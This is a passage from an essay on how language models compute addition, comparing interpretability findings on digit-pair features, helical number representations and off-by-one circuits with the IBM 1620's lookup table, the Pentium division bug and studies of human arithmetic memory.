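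**Other widely reused parts are not world models.** An *induction head* is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) summarises the mechanism. An earlier head marks each token with the token before it. When the current token has appeared before, the induction head finds whatever followed it last time and copies that. This works on names, code and nonsense syllables. *Successor heads*, which Rhys Gould and colleagues described, turn an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as Monday into Tuesday or 3 into 4. Both kinds of head are about as widely useful as any part of a language model, but researchers don't usually call them world models.

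One reply is that a world model has to be a model *of* something, and a digit-pair entry is about numbers, while an induction head copies whatever followed the same token earlier and isn't about anything in particular. That seems right for induction heads, but it means the case for the table rests on what its entries are about rather than on how widely they are reused. Successor heads are a harder case. Mathematicians define addition from the relation "one more than", so a component that computes it everywhere might seem a better candidate for a model of number than the table is. It might equally be a heuristic for continuing lists. This is the same dispute as the one over the digit table, and wide reuse can't settle it because both sides already accept that the component is widely reused.

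The objections suggest treating breadth and content as separate questions. In the table, content is *principled* if neighbouring cases follow from the same source, and *unprincipled* if each has to be right on its own account:

| | Principled content | Unprincipled content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Wide reuse** | Longhand addition, which a person uses for bills, dates and measurements | An induction head, which repeats earlier text whether or not the repetition is correct |
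| **Narrow reuse** | The bred skull network, which builds both halves from one pattern but draws only one picture | The ruler rule for skin lesions |

The digit-pair table belongs in the top row because it is widely reused. Finding it in more kinds of document would not show whether it is a model of addition or a shortcut.

### Three things called reuse

Input reuse and output reuse give different kinds of support. People who call a mechanism shared may instead mean a third thing, *shared change*, where teaching or damaging one entry alters the answers in every context that needs it. The argument from breadth assumes shared change, but most of the evidence for breadth is evidence of input reuse.

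Input reuse shows that different texts activate the same units. It doesn't show that the model depends on them, because other units may be doing the same computation in parallel. Output reuse shows that the result is in a form the model can use for further computation. When Haiku computes (4+5)*3, it has to be able to multiply the 9 as well as print it, so a unit that could only promote the token "9" would not be enough. Neither kind of reuse shows how the units came to hold the right values.

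If changing one set of neurons affects answers in several contexts, those contexts rely on a single store, with no adequate copy elsewhere. The best evidence comes from Feucht and colleagues, who silenced 28 neurons in Llama. Accuracy fell on all four tasks but stayed well above chance. When they instead reversed the sign of the neurons' activity, accuracy fell to 3% for plain sums, 15% for months, 20% for weekdays and 16% for hours, which is much closer to guessing. Reversal is a harsher test than silencing, though, because it adds a false signal that can drown out whatever else supports the right answer.

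Both interventions show that damage is shared across contexts, but accuracy measures only how often the model fails. If two contexts use the same lookup table, the model should also make the same kinds of errors in both.

### The shared-error test

Let $t_c(a,b)$ be the final digit that a model uses for operands ending in $a$ and $b$ in context $c$. If there is one table, then

$$t_c(a,b) = t(a,b)$$

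for every context, so an entry that is wrong in plain sums is wrong by the same amount in citations. If each context has a table of its own, a false value for 6+9 in one tells us nothing about its value in another. When both contexts get the last digit wrong, they should then agree on the wrong digit only by chance. That would be about 11% of the time if all nine wrong digits were equally likely. Real mistakes cluster, so a proper comparison would estimate chance agreement from the mistakes that the model typically makes in each context.

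Suppose that training on plain sums teaches a model that 6+9 ends in 6. The possible arrangements then make different predictions:

| Arrangement | 36+59 | Year of *Polymer* volume 36 | 36+58 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A separate table for each context | 96 | 1995 | 94 |
| One shared table with separate entries | 96 | 1996 | 94 |
| One shared rule that produces the entries | 96 | 1996 | Probably no longer 94 |

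The citation distinguishes the first row from the other two, but wide reuse can't distinguish the shared heuristic in the second row from the unified arithmetic in the third. Only the neighbouring sum can do that. The same error in every context would therefore refute fracture between contexts, but it wouldn't settle whether the model has unified arithmetic or a shared heuristic.

Natural mistakes are a poor way to run the test, because a shared table can produce different errors in different tasks. Llama computed the sum correctly in many of the month problems it got wrong, so comparing only final answers would suggest that months and plain sums use different arithmetic. In Naganna and colleagues' experiments, the same neurons supported a right answer in code and a wrong one in symbols. The test should therefore compare the sums the model computes internally, before it converts them into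 dates or months.

Separate tables can also produce matching errors. Two tables learned from the same text may share any mistake that is common in that text, and a late stage that turns finished results into tokens could introduce the same error into correct results from both. An experimenter can avoid the first problem by introducing the error deliberately, and the second by introducing it where the model computes the sum.

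Feucht and colleagues came close to this when they changed the angles that encode a sum in Llama, which on average shifted the answers to both plain sums and calendar questions to the matching wrong answer. The error was shared in a sense, but they overwrote the result of each addition without changing the components that compute it. The experiment therefore shows that the model represents sums in the same form across these tasks, which is closer to output reuse than to shared change.

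Their work on two neurons that track whether a sum is odd or even examines an earlier step in the computation. Silencing just these two neurons shifted probability from the correct answer to its neighbours. For "six months after August", where the internal sum is 14, this should favour January and March, the months corresponding to 13 and 15. For 6+8, it should favour the numbers 13 and 15. Comparing the two sets of wrong answers question by question would be a small version of the shared-error test.

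Reversing all 28 neurons is less suitable because no single wrong sum would fit the output of every group. If a group of neurons places the sum $n$ on a circle with period $T$, reversing the group's output moves the point to the opposite side, which represents $n + T/2$. The group with period 10 would then indicate a last digit that is off by 5, while the group with period 20 would indicate a sum that is off by 10, which leaves the last digit unchanged. Reversing only the groups with periods 2 and 10 would be better, because their outputs would both fit a number five away from the true sum. If these neurons supplied the whole signal, 6+8 should give 9 or 19, and "six months after August" should give September or July.

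### Adding one to every sum

*Off-by-one addition* can look like evidence that a model changes its whole addition table. The prompt gives a few false sums, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3. The answer should be 6 if the model uses ordinary arithmetic and 7 if it follows the examples.

Ye and colleagues gave this task to six language models, using numbers up to 999 and up to 32 examples. They kept the right answer out of the examples so that a model couldn't copy it. Every model followed the false pattern at least some of the time and improved with more examples. Llama-3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4 were almost perfect after eight. If the examples had rewritten the stored sums, this would be shared change on a large scale, since a handful of false examples changed the answers to sums that weren't among them.

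The researchers found a different mechanism in Gemma-2-9B, using single-digit sums. They ran the model on a prompt with false examples and on one with true examples, copied the output of individual attention heads from one run to the other, and found that three groups of heads mattered. In their interpretation, the model drafts the ordinary answer at each equals sign in the examples, and heads in the first group detect the discrepancy when the next token is one higher. At the final equals sign, a second group, the *function induction heads*, attends to those answers and outputs an "add one" signal. Heads in the last two layers combine this signal with the ordinary sum.

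With 16 examples, Gemma gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. When the researchers replaced the output of six function induction heads with the same heads' output from the prompt with true examples, Gemma gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. Gemma seems to have computed 3+3=6 and then added one. This is output reuse, since a further step takes the ordinary sum as its input and leaves the table unchanged.

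The replacement activity came from a prompt full of true sums, so it may have carried a signal to add normally, as well as removing the signal to add one. A second experiment helps to address this problem. Ye and colleagues took prompts with no addition in them, such as "2=2" followed by "3=", and inserted the heads' outputs from off-by-one addition. Together, these outputs favoured 4 over 3, with each head contributing part of the effect. For example, one promoted the next number up, while another suppressed the original number. The "add one" step can therefore be separated from the addition that normally comes before it.

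The same six heads also contribute to tasks that have little to do with sums. In one, the examples shift every answer to a multiple-choice question by a letter, so that B becomes C. In another, a simple cipher, each letter stands for the letter two places later in the alphabet. Replacing the heads' output sharply reduced success on both tasks, though not to zero. The heads that produce the false sums are therefore widely reused, as a general device for shifting an answer along a series. Wide reuse alone doesn't make this device a model of a subject, since it is hard to say what that subject would be.

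Arithmetic in base 8, which has no digits 8 or 9, shows the difference between correcting an answer and changing a table. In base 8, 25+16 is 43, while the same digits in ordinary arithmetic give 41. A model whose table had switched to base 8 would use the new fact that 5 and 6 leave a final 3. Gemma seems to work out 41 and then sometimes add 2. Ye and colleagues sorted the problems by what has to happen to the ordinary answer, with 100 problems of each kind:

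| What base 8 requires | Example | Gemma changed the right digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the ordinary answer alone | 60+16=76 | 93 |
| Change only the last digit | 25+16=43 (ordinarily 41) | 14 |
| Change both digits | 13+35=50 (ordinarily 48) | 16 |

In most failures, Gemma left the ordinary answer unchanged, and when the six heads' output was replaced, it never adjusted a digit. The researchers conclude that the model can learn a simple correction from examples but struggles when the correction applies only under certain conditions. A score averaged over all the problems would have hidden this difficulty, because the first kind of problem requires no knowledge of base 8.

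The circuit analysis covers only sums with single-digit answers, where the model doesn't have to combine a last digit with an estimate of the answer's size. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that the circuit they found is incomplete. They found similar groups of heads in two Llama models and in Mistral, though the signals from the last group were weaker in Mistral.

Feucht, Naganna, Ye and their colleagues changed prompts or internal activity but not the models' weights, so their results don't settle what would happen if training taught a model one false sum. The obvious experiment is to train a model on plain sums in which 6+9 ends in 6, then test it on citations, tables and calendars that contain no explicit sum. The result could be hard to interpret, because the work on off-by-one addition suggests that training might leave the shared entry intact and add a late correction that applies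 only to plain sums. The false answer would then not appear in the other contexts, even though every context used the same table. To distinguish this from separate tables, the experimenters would have to read the sum in the middle layers, before any late correction could change it.

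## Do people and computers that use memorised tables do arithmetic?

Some systems that plainly can calculate contain lookup tables, although calling something a lookup table usually suggests that it lacks understanding, as in Block's thought experiment about a machine that converses by table lookup. An IBM computer of the 1960s looked up every pair of digits it added, Intel's Pentium chip used a table to divide, and schoolchildren memorise multiplication tables. In these cases we know what happens to the arithmetic when entries are wrong or missing, which is hard to find out about a language model.

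### A computer that looked up its sums

IBM announced the 1620 in 1959 as an inexpensive scientific computer, and kept the price down by leaving out the usual addition circuits. The first model instead held the hundred sums of two digits in memory, at addresses 00300 to 00399. It was nicknamed CADET, for "Can't Add, Doesn't Even Try".

IBM (1965) explains the method in the machine's manual. The computer builds an address out of the two digits it has to add. For 5 and 2, it puts 003 in front of them and reads the digit stored at 00352, which is 7. If a sum is 10 or more, the stored digit has a marker attached, and the computer adds one to the next digit of the second number before looking up the next pair. The manual works through 185+52:

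| Column | Digits to add | Address | Stored digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ones | 5 and 2 | 00352 | 7 |
| Tens | 8 and 5 | 00385 | 3, with a carry |
| Hundreds | 1 and 0, plus the carry | 00311 | 2 |

The 1620 adds 36 and 59 in two lookups. Address 00369 gives 5 with a carry, the carry turns the 5 in 59 into a 6, and address 00336 gives 9. The first entry has the same content as Haiku's "6 and 9" feature, but the 1620 then uses a carry where Haiku uses an estimate. The procedure repeats for each column, so the same hundred entries work for numbers of any length that fits in the memory.

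The computer also subtracts with this table. To find 185 − 52, it adds 948 (which is 1,000 − 52) and drops the final carry. The tens column again uses address 00385, because the 4 in 948 becomes a 5 after a carry from the ones column. If someone changed the 3 at that address to a 4 without changing the carry, the computer would get 247 for 185 + 52 and 143 for 185 − 52. It multiplies digits with a second table but adds the partial products with the first, so the error would spread to multiplication too, and the 1620 would pass the shared-error test.

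IBM warned programmers not to alter the table, because incorrect arithmetic could result. The machine had little protection against this. Each stored digit included a check bit that exposed a damaged digit, but the check could not detect a correctly coded 6 in place of a 5. The machine also did not compare the entries with each other. The fact for 6+9 was at 00369 and the fact for 9+6 was at 00396, so changing the 5 to a 6 only at 00369 would make 36+59 equal 96, while 59+36 would still equal 95.

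Some users altered the table on purpose. In *IBM 1620*, a message to a mailing list about old computers, Snyder (2021) recalls a colleague who, about fifty years earlier, replaced the decimal tables with octal (base 8) ones to process telemetry. In base 8, 5+6 gives 3 and a carry. With those values stored at address 00356, the unchanged carrying procedure correctly gives 25+16=43. Gemma usually failed on problems like this one.

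The trick was awkward to use. The 1620 used the same table to calculate memory addresses, so the programmer had to restore the decimal table each time a program did this. Its subtraction circuits were also still designed for ten digits. Because so many operations shared the table, it was hard to change the arithmetic for only one of them.

This computer can reasonably be said to add, because its table supplies the single-digit facts and its carrying procedure combines them correctly for any pair of numbers. But it could not have worked out the octal table itself. A person who understood base 8 had to do that, so a system can add perfectly with a table and still not meet the stricter definitions of a world model.

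### Five missing entries in the Pentium

The table in Intel's Pentium, released in 1993, holds estimates rather than answers like those in the 1620's table. In ordinary long division, each digit of the result must be exactly right before the next step. The Pentium used a faster method, called SRT division after its three inventors, which tolerates a slightly wrong digit because later digits can be negative.

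When dividing 45,789 by 1,535, the correct first digit is 2, since 1,535 goes into 4,578 twice. If the table gives 3 instead, the remainder is 4,578 − 4,605 = −27. The next digit is then −1, and the two digits together make 3 × 10 − 1 = 29, the same as in long division.

The chip worked in base 4 with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. To choose a digit, it looked up the first 7 bits of the current remainder and 4 bits of the divisor, which gives $2^{11}$ = 2,048 entries. How wrong may an entry be? Let $r$ be the current remainder divided by the divisor, and let $q$ be the chosen digit. Later digits then have to account for $r - q$, and the most they can add up to is

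$$\frac{2}{4} + \frac{2}{16} + \frac{2}{64} + \dots = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The method therefore works only if $|r - q| \le 2/3$. When $r$ is 1.5, $q$ can be either 1 or 2. When $r$ is 2.5, $q$ must be 2, and choosing 0 would leave almost four times as much as all the later digits could make up.

Five table entries contained 0 instead of 2. Intel said a faulty script had left them out. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructs the table from microscope images of the chip, attributes the omission to a mathematical mistake about where the region of 2s should end. It counts 16 missing entries, 11 of which had no effect. The other five caused errors in only about one in 9 billion random divisions, usually in the ninth or tenth decimal digit but in rare cases as early as the fourth significant digit.

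A mathematician named Nicely noticed the fault in 1994 while studying prime numbers. Three Pentium computers gave the wrong value for 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441, but his older computers gave the right one. The table was part of the chip, so any program that divided those two numbers with the chip's division instruction would get the same wrong result. Intel eventually agreed to replace the chips, at a cost of $475 million.

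When people complained that the Pentium divided wrongly, they assumed that it was dividing. The method that used the table was sound, and it determined what each entry should contain. Likewise, using a digit-pair table doesn't mean that a language model isn't adding, if the rest of the circuit combines the entries correctly. Haiku combines a last digit with an estimate, which gives the correct answer as long as the estimate is close enough. This is a weaker guarantee than the IBM 1620's carrying procedure provides.

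The Pentium also shows how much errors can reveal about a mechanism. Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed similar circuits, had no access to Intel's plans, but he found a pattern in the numbers that failed and inferred from it that the chip divided in base 4. He then built a simulation that made the same mistakes and used it to identify the faulty entries. He could have learned almost nothing from the chip's average accuracy, since it was right nearly all the time.

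The Pentium stored its 2,048-cell table in a grid of transistors with 112 active rows, each of which matched a pattern of input bits and could fill many cells at once. One row supplied 64 entries. Intel's repair put a 2 in every unused cell as well as in the missing ones, which made the table more regular and reduced it to 74 rows. *Intel's $475 million error* notes that no particular transistors corresponded to the five missing entries. So a system can behave exactly like a lookup table without storing each entry separately, and damage to one part may then change many entries together.

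### Do adults look up small sums?

*Materials count*, a study of how teaching materials affect young children's addition, describes four ways that children add. For 4+3, a child may count out both numbers and then count everything from 1 to 7, or start at 4 and count "5, 6, 7". A child may also break a problem into easier ones, such as turning 4+7 into 4+6 and one more, or recall the answer from memory. Children use a mixture of these methods, but over the first years of school they generally move from counting towards recall and breaking problems up.

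Psychologists long agreed that adults mostly recall the answers to small single-digit sums, but some researchers now argue that adults count, so fast and automatically that they don't notice. If the older view is right, competent adults use a mental addition table, and we don't normally conclude from this that they can't add.

In 2018 Chen and Campbell reviewed the main evidence for automatic counting and saw no reason to abandon the older view that people retrieve answers from memory. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, replied that some of the review's conclusions depended on excluding problems needed for a proper test of the counting theory. They also disputed Campbell's rival model, in which the answers form an interconnected network in memory.

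People's reports of how they add can show that slow, deliberate counting has disappeared, but not whether recall or automatic counting has replaced it, as *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* points out. The study used brain imaging and found that part of the parietal cortex responds more strongly to changes in the size of very small sums as children get older. It interprets this as a sign of automatic counting, since larger sums take more steps to count. The inference is plausible but not conclusive, because recall could also depend on size, for instance if people practise larger sums less often.

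This dispute is about small sums, so its outcome may not apply to 6+9. But it weakens a simple version of the argument from human memory, because we can't assume that an adult who answers 3+2 at once is recalling a stored fact. In both people and language models, a quick answer without visible steps could come from a table or a procedure.

Multiplication is a safer example. In the *triple-code model* of psychologists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen, people store multiplication facts as verbal associations, like lines of a rhyme, and can recall them without thinking about quantities. They don't learn subtraction by rote in the same way, and may solve it by manipulating quantities. This division between memorised facts and a sense of size loosely resembles Haiku's two paths, although Haiku uses both for a single sum.

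### Patients who lost their tables

Brain damage can take away memorised arithmetic facts but leave a person able to work out the answers. *Concepts and Facts in Calculation* (Hittmair-Delazer et al., 1994) describes a patient who could no longer recall or use the facts of one-digit multiplication and division. He could still reach the right results by using the wide range of more complex arithmetical knowledge he had kept.

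Someone who forgets that 7 × 8 is 56 could double 7 three times to get 14, 28 and 56, or take two sevens away from 70. The first method depends on knowing that multiplying by 8 is the same as doubling three times, and the second on knowing that ten sevens less two sevens are eight sevens. Both facts are relations among entries in the multiplication table, not entries themselves, and someone who knows them can work out a forgotten entry.

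*Impaired Arithmetic Facts But Intact Conceptual Knowledge* (Hittmair-Delazer, Sailer and Benke, 1995) reported the same contrast in a second case, a young man with dyscalculia (a disorder of calculation).

On their own, these two patients might show only that isolated facts are more fragile than general knowledge. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a *double dissociation*, in which one patient loses one ability but keeps another, and a second patient shows the reverse. Such a pair is hard to explain if both abilities depend on the same thing.

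Something close to the reverse does occur. People with severe semantic dementia, who lose their knowledge of what words and objects mean, can still remember arithmetical facts. Several patients have also had more trouble with subtraction than with multiplication, which on the triple-code model means that their sense of quantity was damaged while their memorised table was largely spared. Neither pattern is the exact opposite of the 1994 case, because losing word meanings or subtraction is different from losing the principles of multiplication. But both suggest that a table can still produce right answers after much of the related knowledge is lost, so a correct answer to 7 × 8 from such a patient would be weak evidence of understanding.

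The evidence bears on addition only indirectly. The 1994 patient had lost multiplication and division facts, and in patients who perform differently on multiplication and subtraction, addition has tended to fall between the two. These are also detailed studies of individuals, so they show that a person can lose one arithmetic ability and keep another, but not how arithmetic is usually organised in the mind.

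### The recovery test

The patients' cases suggest testing whether a system can still find an answer by another route when one table entry is removed and the others are left in place. This test doesn't depend on whether the system contains a table. The 1994 patient passes it for multiplication, but the IBM 1620 fails because it uses whatever digit it finds at the address.

The Pentium is an intermediate case. It can compensate for some wrong entries, because a digit that is slightly too large leads to a smaller one at the next step. But it only tolerates errors within a fixed limit, and it can't work out what a missing entry should have been. A language model might show similar tolerance if several groups of neurons support the same answer, and an experimenter could easily mistake that for an ability to work out missing entries.

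Recovery also requires some sign that a fact is missing. A person who has forgotten 7 × 8 usually notices that nothing comes to mind and tries something else. In the Pentium, a missing entry contained 0, which was also a valid digit, so the chip continued the division. Silencing a "6 and 9" feature in a language model creates a similar problem, because the feature is normally inactive whenever the prompt doesn't contain those digits. The rest of the model may therefore receive no sign that anything is wrong.

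The experiments on Haiku and Llama are similar to this test but not the same. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed Haiku's "6 and 9" entry, the model still had its rough estimate but did not find the last digit some other way. However, reversing an entry is harsher than removing it. When Feucht and colleagues silenced the 28 shared neurons in Llama, the model still got some plain sums right. It may have recovered, or the remaining neurons may have been contributing to those sums all along. Researchers could investigate this by looking for parts of the model that become active only after the damage.

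Both experiments also examined an answer the model had to give immediately, whereas rebuilding a multiplication fact from other facts takes several steps.

One objection to comparing a model's table with a person's is that people who recall sums from memory can also count, check their results and work on paper. On this view, we say that people understand addition because of those other abilities, and a language model has no comparable abilities to accompany its table. The objection is right that a person's table isn't what makes them understand. The 1994 patient lost much of his memorised table and still knew how multiplication works.

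But language models can also use other methods by writing out their steps. *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* explains that recalling 5+7 takes a single step, while counting on from 5, or adding 5+5 and then 2, requires people to keep a count or an intermediate result in mind. A model that writes "5+5=10" can read the 10 back from its own text, so a fair comparison with a person should let the model write out its steps.

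Suppose an experimenter silences a model's "6 and 9" entry throughout a conversation and asks it to work out 36+59 step by step. The school method wouldn't help, because its first step is to add 6 and 9. The model would need another route, such as 36+60=96 and then subtracting 1, or 36+4=40 and then adding 55. If it failed when it had to answer at once but reliably reached 95 by routes like these, it would be using relations between sums to replace the missing fact, as the patient did.

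The experimenter would need to rule out two other explanations. The model might have learned "6+9=15" as a piece of text, separately from the table entry, and write it down from there. It might also produce plausible steps while getting the answer from elsewhere, as Haiku did when it described carrying. Changing an intermediate result would help test the second explanation. If the experimenter replaces "36+4=40" with "36+4=41" and the final answer moves from 95 to 96, the model is using the written steps.

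If a model did arithmetic correctly by writing out the steps, that would not show that its digit-pair entries have a common source. It could hold a hundred separate entries for quick answers and a general method for written working, just as a person can memorise a multiplication table and also know how to rebuild it.

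## Are the entries stored one by one or produced by a common rule?

A model's quick answers could come from a rule, even if the units researchers find inside it look like table entries. A rule such as "start at the first digit, count on by the second and drop any ten" gives the final digit of the sum for all hundred pairs of digits without storing any answers. Unlike a list of separate entries, such a rule can't be wrong for 6+9 alone.

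There are $10^{100}$ ways to fill in a list of a hundred digits, and only one is right. A network that stores each entry separately could have learned any of these lists, while one that produces the entries by a common rule has far fewer ways to go wrong, and its mistakes should form a pattern.

### Adding by turning a dial

Adding angles on a dial can give the final digit of a sum without a stored entry for that sum. The dial has ten positions, one for each digit, spaced 36 degrees apart with 0 at the top. For 6+9, the angles are 216 and 324 degrees, which add up to 540, a full turn plus 180, the position of 5. For 6+8, they are 216 and 288 degrees, which add up to 504, a full turn plus 144, the position of 4.

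The ten-position dial ignores the tens, but a dial with a hundred positions, 3.6 degrees apart, includes them. On that dial, 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4, which add up to 342, the position of 95. An error of a few degrees would turn 95 into 94 or 96. The same error matters less on the ten-position dial, where neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart, and less still on a dial that only separates even from odd, where they are on opposite sides. Several dials together give both range and precision, like the hour and minute hands of a clock.

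In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argue that three language models hold numbers in roughly this way. They describe a model's activity for a number $a$ with nine quantities, one for its size and two for its position on each of four circles:

$$B(a) = \Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\,\Big] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10 \text{ and } 100.$$

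They call this shape a helix, because a point that circles while moving along a line traces one. The models were GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98% of the 10,000 two-number sums right. (The first two did far worse for Nikankin and colleagues, who used larger numbers and gave no instructions.)

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark took pairs of sums that differ only in the first number. While GPT-J processed one sum, they replaced its activity for the first number with the activity from the other sum, or with an approximation of that activity. They then measured how much this raised the score of the other sum's answer. At the best layer, the full activity raised it by 8.34 and the helix approximation by 7.21. An approximation using the nine dimensions that capture the most variation raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms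 raised it by 3.09.

The researchers also fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and used it to approximate the other 20%, where it still beat the general-purpose dimensions. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix had no causal effect. So GPT-J's placement of one number can be predicted from its placement of the others, which would not be possible if each number had an unrelated code. This is good evidence of common structure among the numbers, though not yet among the sums.

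Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the sum at the final token, where GPT-J prepares its answer. At some layers, a helix for the sum described the activity better than 27 general-purpose dimensions did. They propose that attention heads bring the helices for the two numbers being added to this token, that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and that later layers turn this into an answer. They call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks.

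GPT-J also represents size along a nearly straight line, which fitted the numbers almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.997$). But when researchers used this line to add numbers as lengths, they got the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Small errors in position matter much more on a line than on a ten-position dial.

The dials also correspond loosely to Haiku's two paths. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises earlier research by Zhou and colleagues, in which long-period waves approximated the size of an answer and short-period waves handled remainders. GPT-J's typical mistake is also the one the nearest-number account predicts. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are ten too low and 27.9% are ten too high. Answers ten too low were no more common when the final digits required a carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore attribute these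 errors to the last stage, where numbers ten away from the right answer also score highly and smaller numbers have a slight advantage.

**The missing step.** They could not find out how the MLPs combine two helices into one. They suspect the identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

For 6 and 9 this gives (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59) = −1, the cosine of 180 degrees. With the matching identity for sines, four products are enough for every pair of digits. But a network could represent both numbers and the answer on circles and still use a list of pairs to get from the numbers to the answer. The study leaves open whether the model uses a list or a rule for this step. The helix for the sum also explained less of the activity in Llama-3.1-8B, so that model may use other methods as well.

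Feucht and colleagues examined this step in Llama, where each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. In calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 shared neurons use one weighted sum for each of the two numbers. In one neuron with period 5, for example, one sum detects whether the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other detects whether the offset leaves a remainder of 1. No single neuron supplies the answer, although this one resembles the entry "0 and 1" in a table of remainders. Its output is a push in one direction on a five-position circle, and the pushes from all the period-5 neurons add up to an arrow that points to the right remainder. In plain addition problems, all 28 neurons mix the two numbers in both weighted sums, which makes them harder to interpret.

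The periods 2 and 5 also allow a shorter list. Two facts determine a final digit, whether it is odd or even and its remainder after division by 5. For 6+9, an even number plus an odd one is odd, and the remainders 1 and 4 add up to 5, which leaves a remainder of 0. The final digit must be 5, the only odd digit divisible by 5. This method needs four entries for odd and even and 25 for the remainders, or 29 instead of 100. So even a model that works entirely from lists doesn't need one entry for each pair of digits.

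### Circles without arithmetic

Researchers usually look for such circles with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into repeating waves. If the activity repeats every ten numbers, the result has a spike at period 10. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that spikes alone are weak evidence of a circle. It reports spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word representations, and even in plain counts of how often each number appears in text.

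In one study, researchers trained several kinds of network on the same 10 billion tokens and tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from each network's initial representation of that number. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a Transformer, the usual design for language models, scored 85. An LSTM, an older design, had a larger spike at period 10 but scored no better than guessing.

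For example, if each number below 100 is placed on a line at the sum of its digits, numbers ending in 6 are on average one step beyond numbers ending in 5, and this pattern produces a spike at period 10. But 6, 15 and 24 all land on 6, so the position doesn't reveal the last digit. Fu and colleagues prove that, in general, a spike is necessary but not sufficient for reading the remainder in this way.

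The researchers also found that a Transformer can develop readable digits without training on sums. When each stretch of training text could contain only one number, the score fell from 85 to 45. It stayed well above guessing because certain words tend to appear with certain numbers. When the researchers redrew every number at random, keeping only the overall frequencies, the score fell to zero, but the spikes remained. A circle of digits can therefore come from ordinary text, and a model could use it either to look up entries in a list or to add angles. The helix intervention is stronger evidence than a spike because it shows that GPT-J uses the circles when it adds.

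Fu and colleagues also trained Transformers from scratch only on addition. Models that added numbers of up to nine digits, reading three digits at a time, reliably developed the expected circles. When totals went up to 999, so that every number was a single token, the result depended on the training method and on chance. Of two runs that differed only in their random starting point, one eventually generalised and the other never did. The task and the network's design are therefore not enough to predict whether it will learn a general method.

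### How a curve can look like a table

The accounts of Haiku and GPT-J may describe similar mechanisms studied with different tools. Anthropic's tools, which allow only a few features to be active at once, can split a continuous curve into separate pieces. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found a clear case of this in Haiku, though the task was not addition.

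Haiku can continue text that has a fixed line width, such as old emails or source code. To know when to start a new line, it must count the characters on the current one, although it receives only tokens. Researchers found ten features that track this count. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, the next between 45 and 65, and so on. On their own, these features look like ten rough entries in a table.

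The researchers then averaged Haiku's activity for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along one twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The ten features mark points on this curve. For most counts, two features are active, and blending them gives the positions between their points, with slight kinks near the points. Changing the activity within the six dimensions to match a different count changed whether Haiku started a new line, so Haiku uses the information in them.

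Haiku also has to compare the count with the width of the line. One attention head does this by rotating the curve for the count so that each position lines up with a slightly larger width. The same rotation works for any line width. Described only in terms of features, the operation becomes many separate pairings, such as a count of 35 to 50 with a width of 40 to 60. Gurnee and colleagues consider both descriptions true, but call the extra length of the feature description a "complexity tax".

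Applying this to addition is an inference, and it fits some features better than others. In Haiku's magnitude path, the features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" cover overlapping ranges, as the character-count features do, so they could easily be pieces of a curve. The "6 and 9" entry has no such overlap, because it is inactive for 6+8. However, a last digit has only ten possible values, so there is nothing between 8 and 9 for a feature to blend. The last digits of two numbers have a hundred combinations, and a tool with 30 million features has more than enough to give each combination its own.

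Comparing the directions of the features can help show whether the entries are stored separately or produced by a common rule. For character counts, features for neighbouring counts point in similar directions, while those for more distant counts point partly away from each other. If the digit-pair entries are parts of one surface, the feature for "6 and 9" should point in a direction more like that of "6 and 8" than that of "6 and 4", since 9 and 4 are opposite each other when the ten digits are arranged in a circle. There would be no reason to expect this order if the entries were stored separately.

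A simple curve does not always fully describe how a model represents numbers, though. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that an ideal helix fit a language model's activity for character counts well between 20 and 150 characters ($R^2 = 0.69$) but poorly when the range extended to 300 (0.18). Extra training aimed at the ideal shape raised the fit within the usual range to 0.93, but the resulting version had a line-breaking error of 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for a version trained on the task itself.

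### A separate circuit for each column

A model might instead use a rule based on place value, storing a list of facts about single digits and applying them to each column separately. *Modular Arithmetic*, by Tanja Baeumel and colleagues, tests whether the neurons that distinguish the digits in one column also control that column of the answer.

The researchers ran a model on two additions, such as 347+231=578 and 261+512=773. They then copied the activity of the neurons for the ones column from the second run into the first. If the columns are independent, the answer should become 573, with only its last digit from the second sum. The table gives how often the prediction changed to exactly the expected number:

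| Model and operation | Ones | Tens | Hundreds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B, addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B, addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B, subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

The swap often failed, especially in the largest model, but its effects were specific. When the researchers swapped the hundreds column in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the expected answer rose from 0.23% to 45.79%, while answers with other combinations of digits gained little. These figures are somewhat favourable, because the researchers selected neurons using whichever cut-off worked best for each column. The groups are also large, together containing about 60% of the neurons in an average layer of Llama 3 8B.

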